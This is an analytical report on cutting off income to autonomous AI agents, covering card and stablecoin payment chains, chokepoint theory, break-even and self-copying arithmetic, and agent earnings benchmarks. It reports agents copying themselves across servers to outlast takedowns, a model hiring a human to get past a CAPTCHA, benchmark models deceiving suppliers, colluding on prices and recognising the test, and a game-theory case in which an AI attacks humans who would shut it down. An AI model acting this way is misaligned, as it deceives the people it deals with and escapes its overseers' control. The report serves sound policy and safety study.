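# Demonetisation as a lever against autonomous AI agents that earn money

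## How AI agents earn, hold and spend money, and who can cut them off

Demonetisation means stopping an actor from receiving, keeping or spending income, rather than shutting it down directly. Banks, card networks and advertising companies have long used it against spammers, click fraudsters and people under sanctions. AI agents, a newer possible target, are programs built on large language models that can sell services, hold money and pay for the computers they run on. Cutting off the income of any that do harm might constrain them, but that depends first on who handles the money.

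Unlike a chatbot, an agent acts, often over many steps. Denton, in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, adopts a definition of an agent as a system that pursues goals without explicit instructions, acts without a human in the loop, behaves as if designed for a specific objective, and plans over time. *SoK*, by Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), defines autonomous financial agents more narrowly, as systems that hold assets or payment credentials, plan and execute transactions themselves without human approval for each one, and deal with outside systems such as exchanges or other agents. This excludes trading bots that follow fixed rules and assistants that wait for a person to confirm.

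Giving AI agents access to money is now an ordinary product feature. In June 2026 Coinbase, a US cryptocurrency exchange, launched a service that lets AI assistants trade and move funds (Riley, 2026, *Coinbase for Agents lets AI assistants trade crypto and move money*). By November the blockchain network Base had added wallets that let agents receive, transfer and spend money (EconoTimes, *AI Agents Gain Wallet Access on Base*).

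### Ways of earning

The simplest way for an agent to earn money is to do freelance programming, design or writing jobs, usually through a marketplace that collects the client's money and passes it on. An agent can also sell things directly, such as data or access to a software service. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes agents that sell analysis and model output, receive payment in their own wallets, and spend it on the computing and storage they need to keep running. Agents can also earn money by trading, which requires a venue that will accept their orders but no customers.

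An agent can earn advertising money by filling websites or video channels with material, for which an advertising network or platform pays by views. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a developer whose agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week through a platform's payment scheme. An agent can also issue a token, a new cryptocurrency that it sells to speculators. Qu and colleagues found that most wallet-holding agents at the time relied on a single source of income, typically issuing tokens.

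The remaining source of income is theft and fraud, where taking the money is itself the harm. Blocking the proceeds comes too late to protect the first victim, though it may protect later ones.

### A card payment, from customer to computing bill

Suppose an agent sells market reports through a website at $20 each. It needs an account that can take card payments, and it cannot simply open one itself. Gong (2026) points out in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that conventional finance requires account opening, identity checks and money-laundering screening, and that the legal principal behind the agent remains a person or an institution. The account is therefore in the name of a person or company, whether real or borrowed.

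*Merchant Processing* (2014), a handbook for US bank examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), describes how a card payment works. The buyer enters a card number on the merchant's website, which sends it to the acquiring bank. This bank receives card payments on the merchant's behalf and is responsible to the card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, for that merchant. It forwards the request over the network to the issuing bank, which gave the buyer the card. The issuing bank approves or declines the payment, and its response returns by the same route. Money moves only later, at settlement, when the issuing bank pays the acquiring bank through the network and the acquiring bank credits the merchant's deposit account, which is often at a third bank.

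Nearly everyone in this chain can stop the $20 payment. The issuing bank can decline the sale. The acquiring bank can refuse the merchant an account, close an existing one, or withhold the proceeds while its fraud staff investigate a suspicious transaction. The bank that keeps the merchant's deposits can freeze them. The network has no direct contract with the merchant, but it can fine an acquiring bank that breaks its rules and eventually expel it. Small sellers often use a payment facilitator (a firm that takes cards for many merchants through its own arrangement with an acquiring bank), which can also drop them.

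The buyer can also have the payment reversed. Under US rules, a credit-card holder has 60 days from receipt of the statement to dispute a charge. The issuing bank gives the buyer a temporary credit, asks the merchant for documents and, if it upholds the complaint, takes the money back from the merchant's account. If the merchant cannot pay, the acquiring bank must, and its exposure can last 180 days. This liability gives acquiring banks a reason to reject sellers who draw complaints, even without pressure from regulators, but much less reason to reject an agent that satisfies its customers and harms other people.

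A seller cut off by one payment processor can sometimes keep taking payments. The OCC observes that merchants can change processors "virtually overnight", so a seller with a clean record may need little money or time to replace a lost account. It also describes factoring, in which one business runs its sales through an account that a bank screened for another.

When the computing bill arrives, the agent's owner becomes the cardholder, and the merchants are the cloud company that rents out the server and the firm that supplies the language model. The owner's issuing bank can decline the charge, and either supplier can refuse the owner's business. However, the bank may know what a shopping agent spent without knowing what the shopper authorised, a gap that bankers discussed at an industry conference covered in PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026).

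### The same payment in a stablecoin

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in common. It records money at addresses, and whoever holds the secret key to an address can spend from it. With a self-custodied wallet, the key holder spends without going through a company or an identity check. The key holder may be the agent's owner or the agent itself. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* describes sealed hardware in which an agent generates its own key, so that even the person who deployed the agent cannot extract the key or sign in its place. Other wallets are run by companies such as Circle, a US firm that runs wallets for business customers and restricts any that send money to, or receive it from, an address under US sanctions.

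Most cryptocurrencies vary widely in price, which makes them awkward for paying bills. A stablecoin is a token meant to match the value of a currency. Usually a company issues it and holds reserves to back it. Circle issues one of the best known, USDC, which tracks the dollar.

To sell its report for USDC, the agent can use x402, an open protocol by which software pays for a web request. The name comes from a long-dormant status code of the web, "402 Payment Required". x402's *Facilitator* gives the sequence:

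1. The buyer's software asks the agent's server for the report.
2. The server replies with code 402 and its payment terms.
3. The buyer's software signs a payment and sends the request again with the signature attached.
4. The server checks the signature, either itself or through a facilitator, a service that verifies payments and submits them to the blockchain.
5. The server prepares the report, and it or the facilitator submits the payment.
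6. Once the blockchain confirms the payment, the server delivers the report.

The buyer in this exchange needs a wallet and no account with anyone, as Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, tells its developers.

Fewer parties can interfere here than on a card network. One is the facilitator. Coinbase, for example, operates one that declines payments involving sanctioned or high-risk addresses. But a facilitator never holds the funds, and a seller refused by one can try another or deal with the blockchain directly, though this takes some engineering work.

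The issuer of the stablecoin has more power. Circle can block an address from sending or receiving its tokens on every blockchain where it issues them, which freezes the whole balance. Its published policy allows this only to meet legal obligations and orders or to address threats to the security of the token network. Under that policy, evidence that an agent does harm would not be enough unless a court or authority acted on it first. *Circle Froze 16 Business Hot Wallets*, by the blockchain compliance vendor AMLBot, reports that Circle blocked roughly 372 addresses holding about $109 million between the token's launch and early 2026. It also reports that the GENIUS Act, the US stablecoin law of July 2025, requires issuers to be able to freeze tokens on a lawful court order. The OCC has since finalised its rules for the issuers it supervises, with a compliance date in January, according to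 PYMNTS's *OCC Finalizes Stablecoin Framework as January Compliance Date Approaches* (2026).

Freezing must also be quick, since a balance can move to a new address in seconds. CryptoSlate's *Circle’s USDC freeze powers face fresh scrutiny* (2026) lists 15 thefts since 2022, totalling $420 million, in which Circle allegedly acted slowly. The agent can also switch from USDC to a token that no company can freeze, since x402 works with any token in the ERC-20 format, the common standard on Ethereum and related blockchains.

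Nobody in this chain can force a reversal as a card issuer can. In *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?*, the lawyers Klungness, Rosenthal and colleagues explain that the sender pushes a crypto payment out, and that US protections against unauthorised transfers from bank accounts do not extend to crypto rails. A dissatisfied buyer must generally rely on the seller to return the money. They add that a platform able to pause or redirect its users' payments may need money-transmission licences, while one that only passes instructions along is less likely to. A company that wants to avoid licensing therefore has a reason to build a platform that cannot block payments.

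To pay an ordinary bill, an agent that earns cryptocurrency must use an off-ramp, a service that turns cryptocurrency into ordinary money or goods. Denton regards off-ramps as chokepoints (intermediaries that many transactions must pass through and that can block them), because most procurement and hiring still runs through regulated finance. There is no settled view on where along the route identity checks should happen, because a stablecoin may pass through several wallets before anyone redeems it (PYMNTS, *Stablecoin KYC Debate Moves to Exchanges and Wallets*, 2026).

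An agent that buys only computing may never need an off-ramp, a service that converts cryptocurrency into ordinary money. *The Agent Economy* (2026) envisages agents that automatically set aside part of their revenue to rent processors, and Qu and colleagues list services, including OpenRouter, that already sell access to language models for cryptocurrency. The supplier then converts the cryptocurrency, so an identity check at that point identifies a computing company with a real business, not the agent. The supplier can still refuse the sale. Daodu (2026), in *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto*, reports that Amazon and JPMorgan block agents that are able to pay.

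x402 itself is not tied to stablecoins. The foundation that took over the protocol in July 2026 has 40 members, Visa, Mastercard and American Express among them, and the Linux Foundation (2026) describes support for cards as well as tokens. Who can refuse an x402 payment therefore depends on the payment rail underneath it, that is, on the system that actually moves the money.

### Levers on income and levers on the machine

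Payment-rail controls are refusals, limits, holds, freezes or reversals by the parties that move or store money: banks, card networks, facilitators, stablecoin issuers, wallet providers and off-ramps. They apply to any income that travels over the rail, whatever its source, and to spending.

Advertising exclusion is narrower. An advertising network or platform stops an actor from earning from advertisements by rejecting or closing its publisher account, or by withholding its unpaid earnings. The agent's pages can stay online, and its other income continues.

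A revenue audit checks an actor's declared income against independent records of what it received and spent. It may expose income that an owner hid or misdescribed, but a bank, tax office or court has to act on the findings, because the audit itself doesn't stop any money. An audit also requires someone to declare the income. A public blockchain shows every amount and address but not who holds the key to each address.

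All three differ from switching off the server, which the cloud host or the operator can do, and from withdrawing the model. A model's developer can withdraw it by refusing the agent's requests, but not if the agent runs on a downloaded copy. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) treats it as a misconception that a wallet makes an agent autonomous, since whoever administers the servers can still shut them down. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes an agent on the Solana blockchain that halts automatically when its wallet is empty. It also halts when its operator stops one supporting process, however much money the wallet holds. A demonetised agent, by contrast, can keep working until its prepaid computing expires.

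Cutting off an agent's income is slower than having its host shut it down, but it could help when no single host can stop the agent. Qu and colleagues describe such a case, in which an agent can rent new servers and copy itself onto them, and survives as long as copies start faster than others take them down. Each copy costs money, so a loss of funds could slow the copying. Denton adds that authorities can restore financial access if their fears prove exaggerated.

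### Three kinds of target

How any of these levers works depends on who stands behind the agent.

An *illicitly operated agent* is a tool that a person runs for unlawful profit. The agent's income belongs in effect to that person, so losing it weakens their motive to continue. But the operator can pay the agent's bills from other funds, open accounts under false names and change the scheme. Spammers and click fraudsters are the closest precedent.

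A *drifting agent* has a lawful owner who set it to earn money and did not intend what followed. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent that optimises for revenue may discover that illicit or grey-market work pays better than honest work and move towards it by trial and error. The owner can be identified, and has a bank account and something to lose. Holding a payment could therefore matter chiefly because it warns the owner, who can then correct the agent or turn it off. Regulators can also reach the firms involved. According to Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority told companies in November 2026 to work out which activities need authorisation when their agents start transactions or move money.

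An *undirected agent* is a self-funding agent (one whose income covers its running costs) that nobody directs any longer. A developer might release one on purpose, as an experiment, or one might come about by accident. *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, for example, speculates about agents that outlive their owners. No sponsor would cover a shortfall, so losing its income could in principle end such an agent, but nobody would be there to answer an identity check or file accounts for an audit. In April 2026, Qu and colleagues knew of no fully self-sustaining agent of this sort. They expect arrangements that pay the developer a share to come before fully independent ones. A developer who shares a wallet with the agent can stop it by withdrawing the funds.

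### Harms that need no income

An agent can do a lot of damage without earning anything. If a hostile government or a determined individual pays its bills, it can break into computers, harass people or spread propaganda for as long as the sponsor keeps paying. An agent running on stolen computing power has no bills to pay. A single act, such as deleting a company's records or publishing private ones, may be over before any bill is due.

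Other harms require an agent to spend money but not to earn it. Denton recounts how OpenAI's Operator, shopping for a journalist, spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking for confirmation. A card limit might have prevented the purchase, but auditing the agent's revenue would not have helped, because it had none. Denton also claims more broadly that AI systems without financial access cannot act at a meaningful scale in today's economy. This is plausible for agents that must buy what they use, but much less plausible for agents whose computing someone else has already paid for.

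## What losing income does to an agent: the economic theory

Denton's claim about scale is part of a longer argument he published in September 2025 for governing AI agents through the financial system. The argument has three premises: money makes agents more capable, finance runs through a few institutions that can observe and refuse payments, and an authority that withdraws an agent's access can later restore it.

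### Money as a capability and as a control

The first premise starts from "unhobbling", a word that Denton takes from the AI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. It means a large improvement in what a trained model can do that needs little extra computing, such as connecting the model to a web browser. Access to money may be another example. An agent with money can trade with people and other agents, leaving them the tasks they do more cheaply. It can rent computers to copy itself onto, buy advertising to change what people think of AI, or hire someone to get past an obstacle. In 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 hired a worker through Taskrabbit, an odd-jobs marketplace, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep software out.

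*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) supports the same point, quoting a description of agents' inability to hold and spend currency as a "huge limiting factor". These examples show only that money helps agents, and they don't measure how much. If an agent can do the same harm more slowly without money, cutting off its money does little more than delay the harm.

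Denton supports the second premise by analogy with the regulation of AI training. Governments have tried to control the most powerful models by regulating the computing power used to train them, because they can detect and measure computing power, few companies supply it, and those companies can refuse customers. Payments have similar features. They come in exact amounts, and the law already requires large banks, card networks and exchanges to monitor them and block illegal ones. Payment controls can also reach a model after its release, when it is too late to control its training. Denton asks only for enough centralisation to "impose adequate frictions on undesired behaviour", not for perfect enforcement.

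He calls the third premise "reversible unhobbling": authorities give agents a useful tool in a form that they can take back. The resulting policy is a two-tier financial system, which would leave people's control of their own money alone and fence off the money that agents control. He lists five options:

1. mandatory registration of wallets that agents control;
2. tighter management of APIs, the interfaces through which one program calls on another;
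3. restrictions on what an agent's wallet may pay for, or caps on the number or value of its payments;
4. systems that flag unusual payments by agents and escalate them;
5. powers, prepared in advance, to deny service to agents in high-risk situations.

Denton suggests that central banks might hold the emergency powers where financial stability is at stake and that consumer regulators might run the register, though he also considers a new authority for agents. All five options work best when an institution knows that an agent is making the payment. An owner who gives an agent a personal bank card puts the agent in the human tier, and Denton expects the boundary between human and agent activity to blur.

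He gives two answers to the objection that agents will use cryptocurrency instead. First, they will still need off-ramps, though this is less convincing for an agent that buys only computing. Second, decentralised systems also tend to concentrate over time, so exchanges and stablecoin issuers are likely to become chokepoints too. He allows that crypto may stay decentralised, and suggests that compliance might then have to work through decentralised identity systems or the design of smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain.

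### How chokepoints form

The idea that networks concentrate comes partly from *Weaponised interdependence*, in which the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) examine how systems that businesses built for efficiency became instruments of state coercion. They describe an economic network as nodes, such as banks, and the ties between them. Newcomers tend to connect to nodes that already have many ties, because a service is worth more when more people use it and because central nodes have better information. Small early advantages therefore grow, and a few nodes become hubs. It is then hard for any one user to leave a hub unless many others leave at the same time.

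Their main example is SWIFT, the system that carries payment instructions between banks. A group of European and American banks created it in the 1970s, partly because they feared depending on a rival system from the bank now called Citibank. SWIFT then became a hub itself. About 500 firms in 22 countries used it in 1977, and some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries used it by 2016.

A government with power over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, and can shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. Lawfare gives an example of each. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States used SWIFT data to find organisations that funded terrorist groups. In 2012, the United States and Europe made SWIFT cut off Iranian banks.

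To both collect information from a hub and make it exclude others, a government needs the hub on its territory and laws and agencies that can give it orders. Farrell and Newman found that the United States could collect information from its internet companies on a vast scale but had no institution able to make them exclude other countries. Authorities are in a similar position with public blockchain tokens that have no issuer. They can watch the transfers, as anyone can, but they have nobody to order to stop them.

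The theory has two limits. Some markets, such as oil, never form hubs because they have too many buyers and sellers for any single point to control. Using a chokepoint also gives its targets a reason to stop depending on it. Farrell and Newman mention Russia's reported interest in a blockchain payment system after Western threats to cut it off from SWIFT, and accept that such a system could weaken chokepoints. Qu and colleagues find the same incentive among the developers of agents. A developer whose agent keeps losing accounts can protect its revenue by making the agent less dependent on any one platform, so frequent cut-offs may encourage developers to build agents that are harder to cut off.

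Applying a theory about states to software raises another difficulty. A national banking system excluded from SWIFT cannot rejoin under a new name, but an agent's owner may be able to open another account at the same bank or card processor. The exclusion then achieves little, even though the hub remains as central as ever. A hub is a chokepoint for agents only if its identity checks connect the new account to the old one.

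### The break-even condition and four levels of independence

How much an agent suffers from exclusion depends on how far it pays its own way. Qu and colleagues call an agent self-funding when its expected revenue over some period, such as a day or a week, at least equals its operating costs over the same period:

E[R] ≥ C(inference) + C(tools) + C(cloud) + C(transactions) + C(retries)

*E[R]* is expected revenue. Inference means running the language model, tools are the outside services the agent pays to use, and cloud covers rented servers and storage. Transaction costs are the fees on cryptocurrency payments. The last term is the money the agent wastes on failed attempts, which can be large if it works for hours and then has to start again.

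This break-even condition marks the second of four levels of independence:

- **Level 1.** The agent can use tools and carry out long tasks, but a sponsor supplies its accounts and computing. Stopping the program or revoking its credentials ends it.
- **Level 2.** The agent controls its own funds and breaks even. It still depends on a particular host or an account with an identity check, so shutting that down can disable it whatever its balance.
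- **Level 3.** The agent can rent new servers, transfer its keys and memory to them, and carry on there without human help.
- **Level 4.** The agent can also revise its own strategies, tools and code, test the changes, and keep going when platforms change their rules.

At Level 1, the sponsor bears the loss of income. At Level 2, the loss threatens the agent directly, and at Level 3 it also limits the number of copies. A Level 4 agent would be affected in the same way, but it could look for new customers or a new payment rail by itself, which should shorten the interruption.

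The condition concerns averages, and an agent that breaks even on average can still run out of money in a bad week. Its survival also depends on its savings, how long an interruption lasts, and the switching cost, meaning the money and time it needs to replace what it lost.

### A worked example

A hypothetical agent costs $30 a day to run. It earns $30 a day from a freelance marketplace (channel A) and $10 a day from a small website (channel B). It therefore gains $10 a day, and it has $200 in reserve.

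Suppose the marketplace closes the agent's account. The agent now earns $10 a day against costs of $30, so it loses $20 a day, and a replacement account costs $50. If getting the replacement takes 5 days, the interruption costs 5 × $20 + $50 = $150, and the agent survives with $50 left. If it takes 10 days, the interruption costs 10 × $20 + $50 = $250, which is more than the agent's $200, and the agent stops running.

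Cheaper models might halve the running costs to $15 a day. Channel B would cover most of that, so the daily loss during the interruption would fall from $20 to $5. Ten days without channel A would then cost only 10 × $5 + $50 = $100.

| Running costs per day | Days without channel A | Cost of the interruption | Left from $200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | 5 | $150 | $50 |
| $30 | 10 | $250 | none: the agent ends |
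| $15 | 10 | $100 | $100 |

The agent can survive an interruption of up to 7.5 days at its original costs and up to 30 days at half those costs. Halving costs quadruples the time for which a bank or marketplace must keep the agent out, because the agent's reserves cover the gap between its costs and its remaining income, and that gap has shrunk by three-quarters. As models become cheaper to run, a cut-off of a given length will do less damage to an agent whose income stays steady.

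The example also qualifies Denton's third premise. If an authority restores the account on the eleventh day, the agent has already run out of money, and someone would have to pay to start it again. Restoring the account may therefore not undo the effects of a mistaken cut-off on a lawful business that depends on the agent.

### Repeated cut-offs

A single closure is a poor guide to a campaign in which platforms keep finding and closing the agent's accounts. What matters then is how long each account lasts compared with the time and money needed to replace it. Over one full cycle of an account's life and the gap that follows, average daily income after paying for replacements is:

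income from B + (income from A × days the account lasts − replacement cost) ÷ (days it lasts + days to replace it)

If channel A's accounts last 3.5 days and each takes 3.5 days and $50 to replace, the agent averages $10 + ($105 − $50) ÷ 7, or about $18 a day, far below the $30 it needs. Starting with a working account and $200, it runs out of money in its third week. If accounts last 60 days and replacement is unchanged, the average is $10 + ($1,800 − $50) ÷ 63.5, or about $38 a day. Enforcement then costs the agent little more than $2 a day, and its savings keep growing.

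With running costs of $30, the break-even point lies between these cases, at an average account life of 12 days. Enforcement that cuts the average from 60 days to 20 would close three times as many accounts, but the agent would still cover its costs. With running costs of $15, the break-even point falls to 2.7 days, so even the agent that loses its account every 3.5 days would cover its costs.

Enforcers can also make lost accounts slower to replace. If accounts last 60 days but stricter identity checks lengthen the time to replace one from 3.5 days to 27.5, the agent only just breaks even. Slowing replacement may be easier than speeding up detection, because it requires careful checks when an account is opened but no knowledge of what the agent does afterwards. However, it also burdens every honest newcomer. This arithmetic shows only which quantities matter, and how long accounts last after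 a cut-off and how much agents earn still have to be measured.

### Money and copies

At Level 3, losing one agent matters less because others may carry on. Qu and colleagues' condition for survival is that copies start faster than they are removed, or λ(spawn) > λ(takedown).

Money affects the left side of this inequality. Suppose that launching a copy of the invented agent costs $200, enough to give it the same reserves as the original. With an uninterrupted surplus of $10 a day, each agent can afford one copy every 20 days, so the family shrinks only if hosts remove agents, on average, within 20 days of their start. If channel A's accounts last 60 days, the surplus falls to about $7.50 and each copy takes about 26 days to pay for, which gives hosts almost a week longer. If accounts last only 12 days, there is no surplus and the copying stops. Demonetisation too weak to bankrupt any one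 agent can therefore still help people trying to shut the agents down.

If the copies share a wallet, one freeze affects them all, but if they use separate wallets, an investigator has to find each one. A small family of copies can also die out by chance. Even if copies start twice as fast as they disappear, a family that begins with a single agent has an even chance of eventually dying out, under the simplest assumptions that copies start and disappear independently and at constant rates.

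### Reserves, sponsors and stolen computing

An agent with enough savings can wait out a loss of income. With $2,000 in reserve, the invented agent could survive without channel A for more than three months. Stopping its income would then be much less effective than freezing its balance, which would leave it unable to pay the first day's shortfall. An agent could also suspend most of its work and keep only its files in storage until it finds another source of money. Qu and colleagues note that an agent need not be profitable all the time, and that intermittent periods of profit may be enough. But suspending work also suspends any harm the work was doing, so the cut-off achieves something even if the agent survives.

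An outside sponsor can cover the shortfall, which is $20 a day in the example, but whether it will depends on its motive. Someone who runs the agent for profit makes $10 a day when its accounts are secure and loses about $12 a day when they last 3.5 days, so they have good reason to give up or find another scheme. A government that wants the propaganda or the stolen files can easily afford $12 a day.

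An agent that runs on stolen computing has no bills, so it can break even on almost no revenue. The owner of the machines may notice the load and remove the program. Losing income is still likely to push agents towards theft, because an agent that can no longer pay for computing has a stronger reason to steal it.

### A wallet that nobody can close and a server that somebody can

Self-custodied wallets weaken the theory in another way. Qu and colleagues point out that nobody can disable such a wallet at the level of the blockchain itself, so the agent never has to replace it. The wallet does not bring back channel A's customers if they pay only by card. But if customers who account for two-thirds of A's revenue will pay in stablecoins, the channel still yields $20 a day, and with $10 from channel B the agent breaks even without replacing anything. The strength of the control therefore depends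 on how many buyers would switch to another payment method to keep buying from the agent. Few members of the general public may do so, but nearly all buyers may if they are themselves agents.

The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* points out that such a wallet does not protect the agent from its host. The survey distinguishes "intelligence autonomy", the ability to act on one's own perception and learning, from "execution autonomy", which is resistance to tampering, censorship and shutdown. A wallet provides neither; it only lets an agent pay without a person approving each payment, which ordinary financial systems can also allow.

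The point about hosts is sound at Levels 1 and 2, but it counts against demonetisation as much as for it, because a cooperative host can act faster than any bank. Payment controls add the most when no host can or will stop the agent but a financial institution will. Such cases may be few, since an agent that can spread across many hosts can probably also manage several payment accounts. Qu and colleagues say that centralised control by hosts, platforms and governments affects how common such agents are but cannot rule them out.

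The survey also credits blockchain payments with neutrality, meaning that the system treats transactions by agents and people the same way. This is an obstacle for Denton's two-tier system, because the lower tier requires telling the two apart. The companies around the blockchain would have to apply his controls.

### The case for letting AIs earn

The agent described so far has only costs and income. It may also have choices, and exclusion changes what it stands to lose by choosing wrongly. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) use this point to argue for nearly the opposite of demonetisation. They propose that the law should let future AI systems that are at least as capable as people, but have different goals, make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them.

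Their argument begins with a game between humans and an AI. Each side can attack the other, which for humans includes shutting the AI down or retraining it, or can leave the other alone. The numbers are illustrative:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. It gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side stays peaceful, and 1,000 instead of nothing if the other side attacks. Both therefore attack and end up with 1,000 each, although both would have had 3,000 in peace. Threatening the AI with fines or other penalties does not deter it, because it already expects humans to shut it down and so has nothing more to lose.

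Salib and Goldstein suppose that if courts enforce ordinary contracts between humans and AIs, each exchange brings each side a payoff of 3. One exchange is worth far less than a successful attack, but exchanges can continue, and an attack ends them. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned more than 5,000. This requires property rights, since an AI gains nothing from a contract if its owner or a government can take the proceeds.

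The calculation leaves out discounting, which counts later gains for less than immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean that more exchanges are needed. That is true only if the discount is very small. If there is a fixed chance after every exchange that trade will end for good, the expected total is 3 divided by that chance, which exceeds 5,000 only if the chance is below 1 in 1,667. At a higher risk, no number of further exchanges makes up the difference. The exact threshold depends on the invented payoffs, but the same reasoning applies to real accounts. An AI that expects to lose its income whatever it does has little reason to protect it.

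Their evidence comes from human conflicts. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today, and in a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings concern people, who had many other reasons to act as they did, and don't test how software responds to the prospect of losing income.

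Salib and Goldstein's reasoning extends to payment cut-offs. Suppose the invented agent could make $300 from a fraud, with an even chance that its banks discover it and exclude the agent permanently. If the agent could otherwise expect 100 more days of honest surplus at $10 a day, the fraud would lose it $500 on average, so it does better by staying honest. If banks already refuse all agents, it has no honest surplus to lose, and the fraud is worth $300. Fraud is also the better choice if banks close the agent's accounts every few days however it behaves, because it then has little surplus to lose.

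Exclusion could push an agent towards crime even if the agent never reasons about the future. An agent that finds profitable work by trial and error, as in the drift that Qu and colleagues describe, will do more of whatever still pays once its lawful channels close. It could also drift into fraud while those channels are open, because undetected fraud may pay better than lawful work.

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that letting AIs earn also makes them more powerful, because wealth buys resources. They would give AIs no right to improve themselves, to keep their activities private or to reproduce without oversight, so their proposal is compatible with registered wallets and limits on what AIs spend on copies of themselves. They also concede that the incentive for peace disappears if humans no longer have anything AIs want to buy. They expect human work to keep some value for a long time,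 even after AIs do every task better, because an AI's time may be too valuable to spend on the tasks where its advantage is smallest.

Proposals differ on how secure an AI's property should be. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that AIs should have inalienable ownership of their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and of the computing they need to exist. An agent would then not have to pay for that computing, so losing its income could no longer end it. The paper considers the objection that a superintelligent system might accept this bargain only while it suited its interests, and replies that such a system would have rational grounds to stay loyal. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues instead that legal rights can coexist with a power to shut an AI down, provided that due process governs the use of that power. The equivalent for money would be an account that authorities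 can freeze for a stated reason, with the holder able to contest the freeze.

Qu and colleagues suggest a limited legal status with a similar effect. It would let an agent hold assets, pay fines and post a bond, which gives even a poor agent something to lose. They warn that full legal personality could let developers blame their software, and they would also keep those who enable or profit from an agent liable.

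Exclusion and lawful income can therefore work together if exclusion is a penalty for misconduct and lawful income is available to agents that behave. They conflict when exclusion applies to all agents by default. Denton's reasoning applies best to an agent with small savings and identifiable accounts, whose unlawful alternatives pay badly or take a long time to set up. Salib and Goldstein's reasoning requires that the agent, or its owner, plans ahead and has good reason to expect that good conduct will keep the accounts open. Where crime is easy to take up and hard to detect, exclusion pushes the agent towards crime, and access to lawful income does not prevent it.

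## Controlled tests of what AI agents can earn and buy

The agent in the worked example was hypothetical, earning $40 a day and costing $30 a day to run. Researchers have measured what real models earn in simulated businesses, real shops, freelance jobs and searches for flaws in blockchain programs. The best models now make steady profits in simulation, but they have mostly lost money with real customers. Few of these tests measure both revenue and running costs, the two sides of the break-even condition. Qu and colleagues point out that an agent can finish a job and still lose money on it, and that researchers lack benchmarks that count the two together.

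### A simulated vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) had models run a simulated vending machine, partly because many scenarios of dangerous AI require a system to acquire capital. The agent ordered stock, set prices and paid a daily fee. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that collapsed. Agents misread delivery schedules or forgot orders, and then rarely recovered. One Claude model tried to contact the FBI after coming to believe that someone had hacked its bank account, according to a Japanese summary of the history of Andon Labs, the company behind the test (technews, 2026, *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由*).

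Andon Labs has since replaced the test with a harder one, *Vending-Bench 2*, which gives the agent $500 and one simulated year. The agent looks for suppliers on the internet, bargains with them by email, and pays $2 a day for the vending machine. If it misses that fee for more than ten days in a row, it goes bankrupt and the run ends. Some suppliers cheat or go out of business, and customers can demand refunds at any time. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over several runs.

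In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Vending-Bench 2 with $15,515, a profit of about $41 a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol followed with $14,428, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had $11,182. The record has risen by roughly $800 a month but is still far below what a strong human strategy would make, which Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* puts at about $63,000, citing an estimate by Andon Labs.

Claude Fable 5.2 is one of the strongest public models, yet in November it came only 12th in a test of running a vending machine for a year. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that the model recognised the test and remembered the paper about it, including that each product has a price elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. It thought a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap. It also placed orders too small to get wholesale prices and bargained weakly. Its rank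 may therefore understate what it would earn in a market it believed was real.

What the model remembered also points to the largest gap between the simulation and a real business, which is that the agent never has to find customers because a formula generates them.

Computing costs could take much of the profit. A run uses 60 to 100 million output tokens, the word fragments that a model writes. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, the agent's instructions mention a price of $100 per million. At that price the bill would come to between $6,000 and $10,000. GPT-6 Astra could pay it and keep at least $5,000 of its profit, but the tenth-ranked model, with a balance of $7,343, would have little or nothing left. (If the simulation already deducts the charge, both are better off than this.)

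Some of the agents' profit comes from conduct that a real supplier might report. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), all three models deceived suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that in an earlier version with competing machines, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon undercut it. Only bankruptcy ends a run early, so these scores don't show what the same agents would earn if complaints could lead to them losing an account.

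### Shops with real customers

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs put a Claude model in charge of a real vending machine in Anthropic's office, in an experiment called Project Vend. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) reports that the model could research suppliers, answer customers, set prices and manage stock, but lost money in the first phase because its mistakes added up and customers talked it into discounts. It also gave goods away, refused good deals and hallucinated that it had a body. The second phase went better, but the partners had changed the model, instructions, tools and division of roles all at once, so nobody can tell which change helped.

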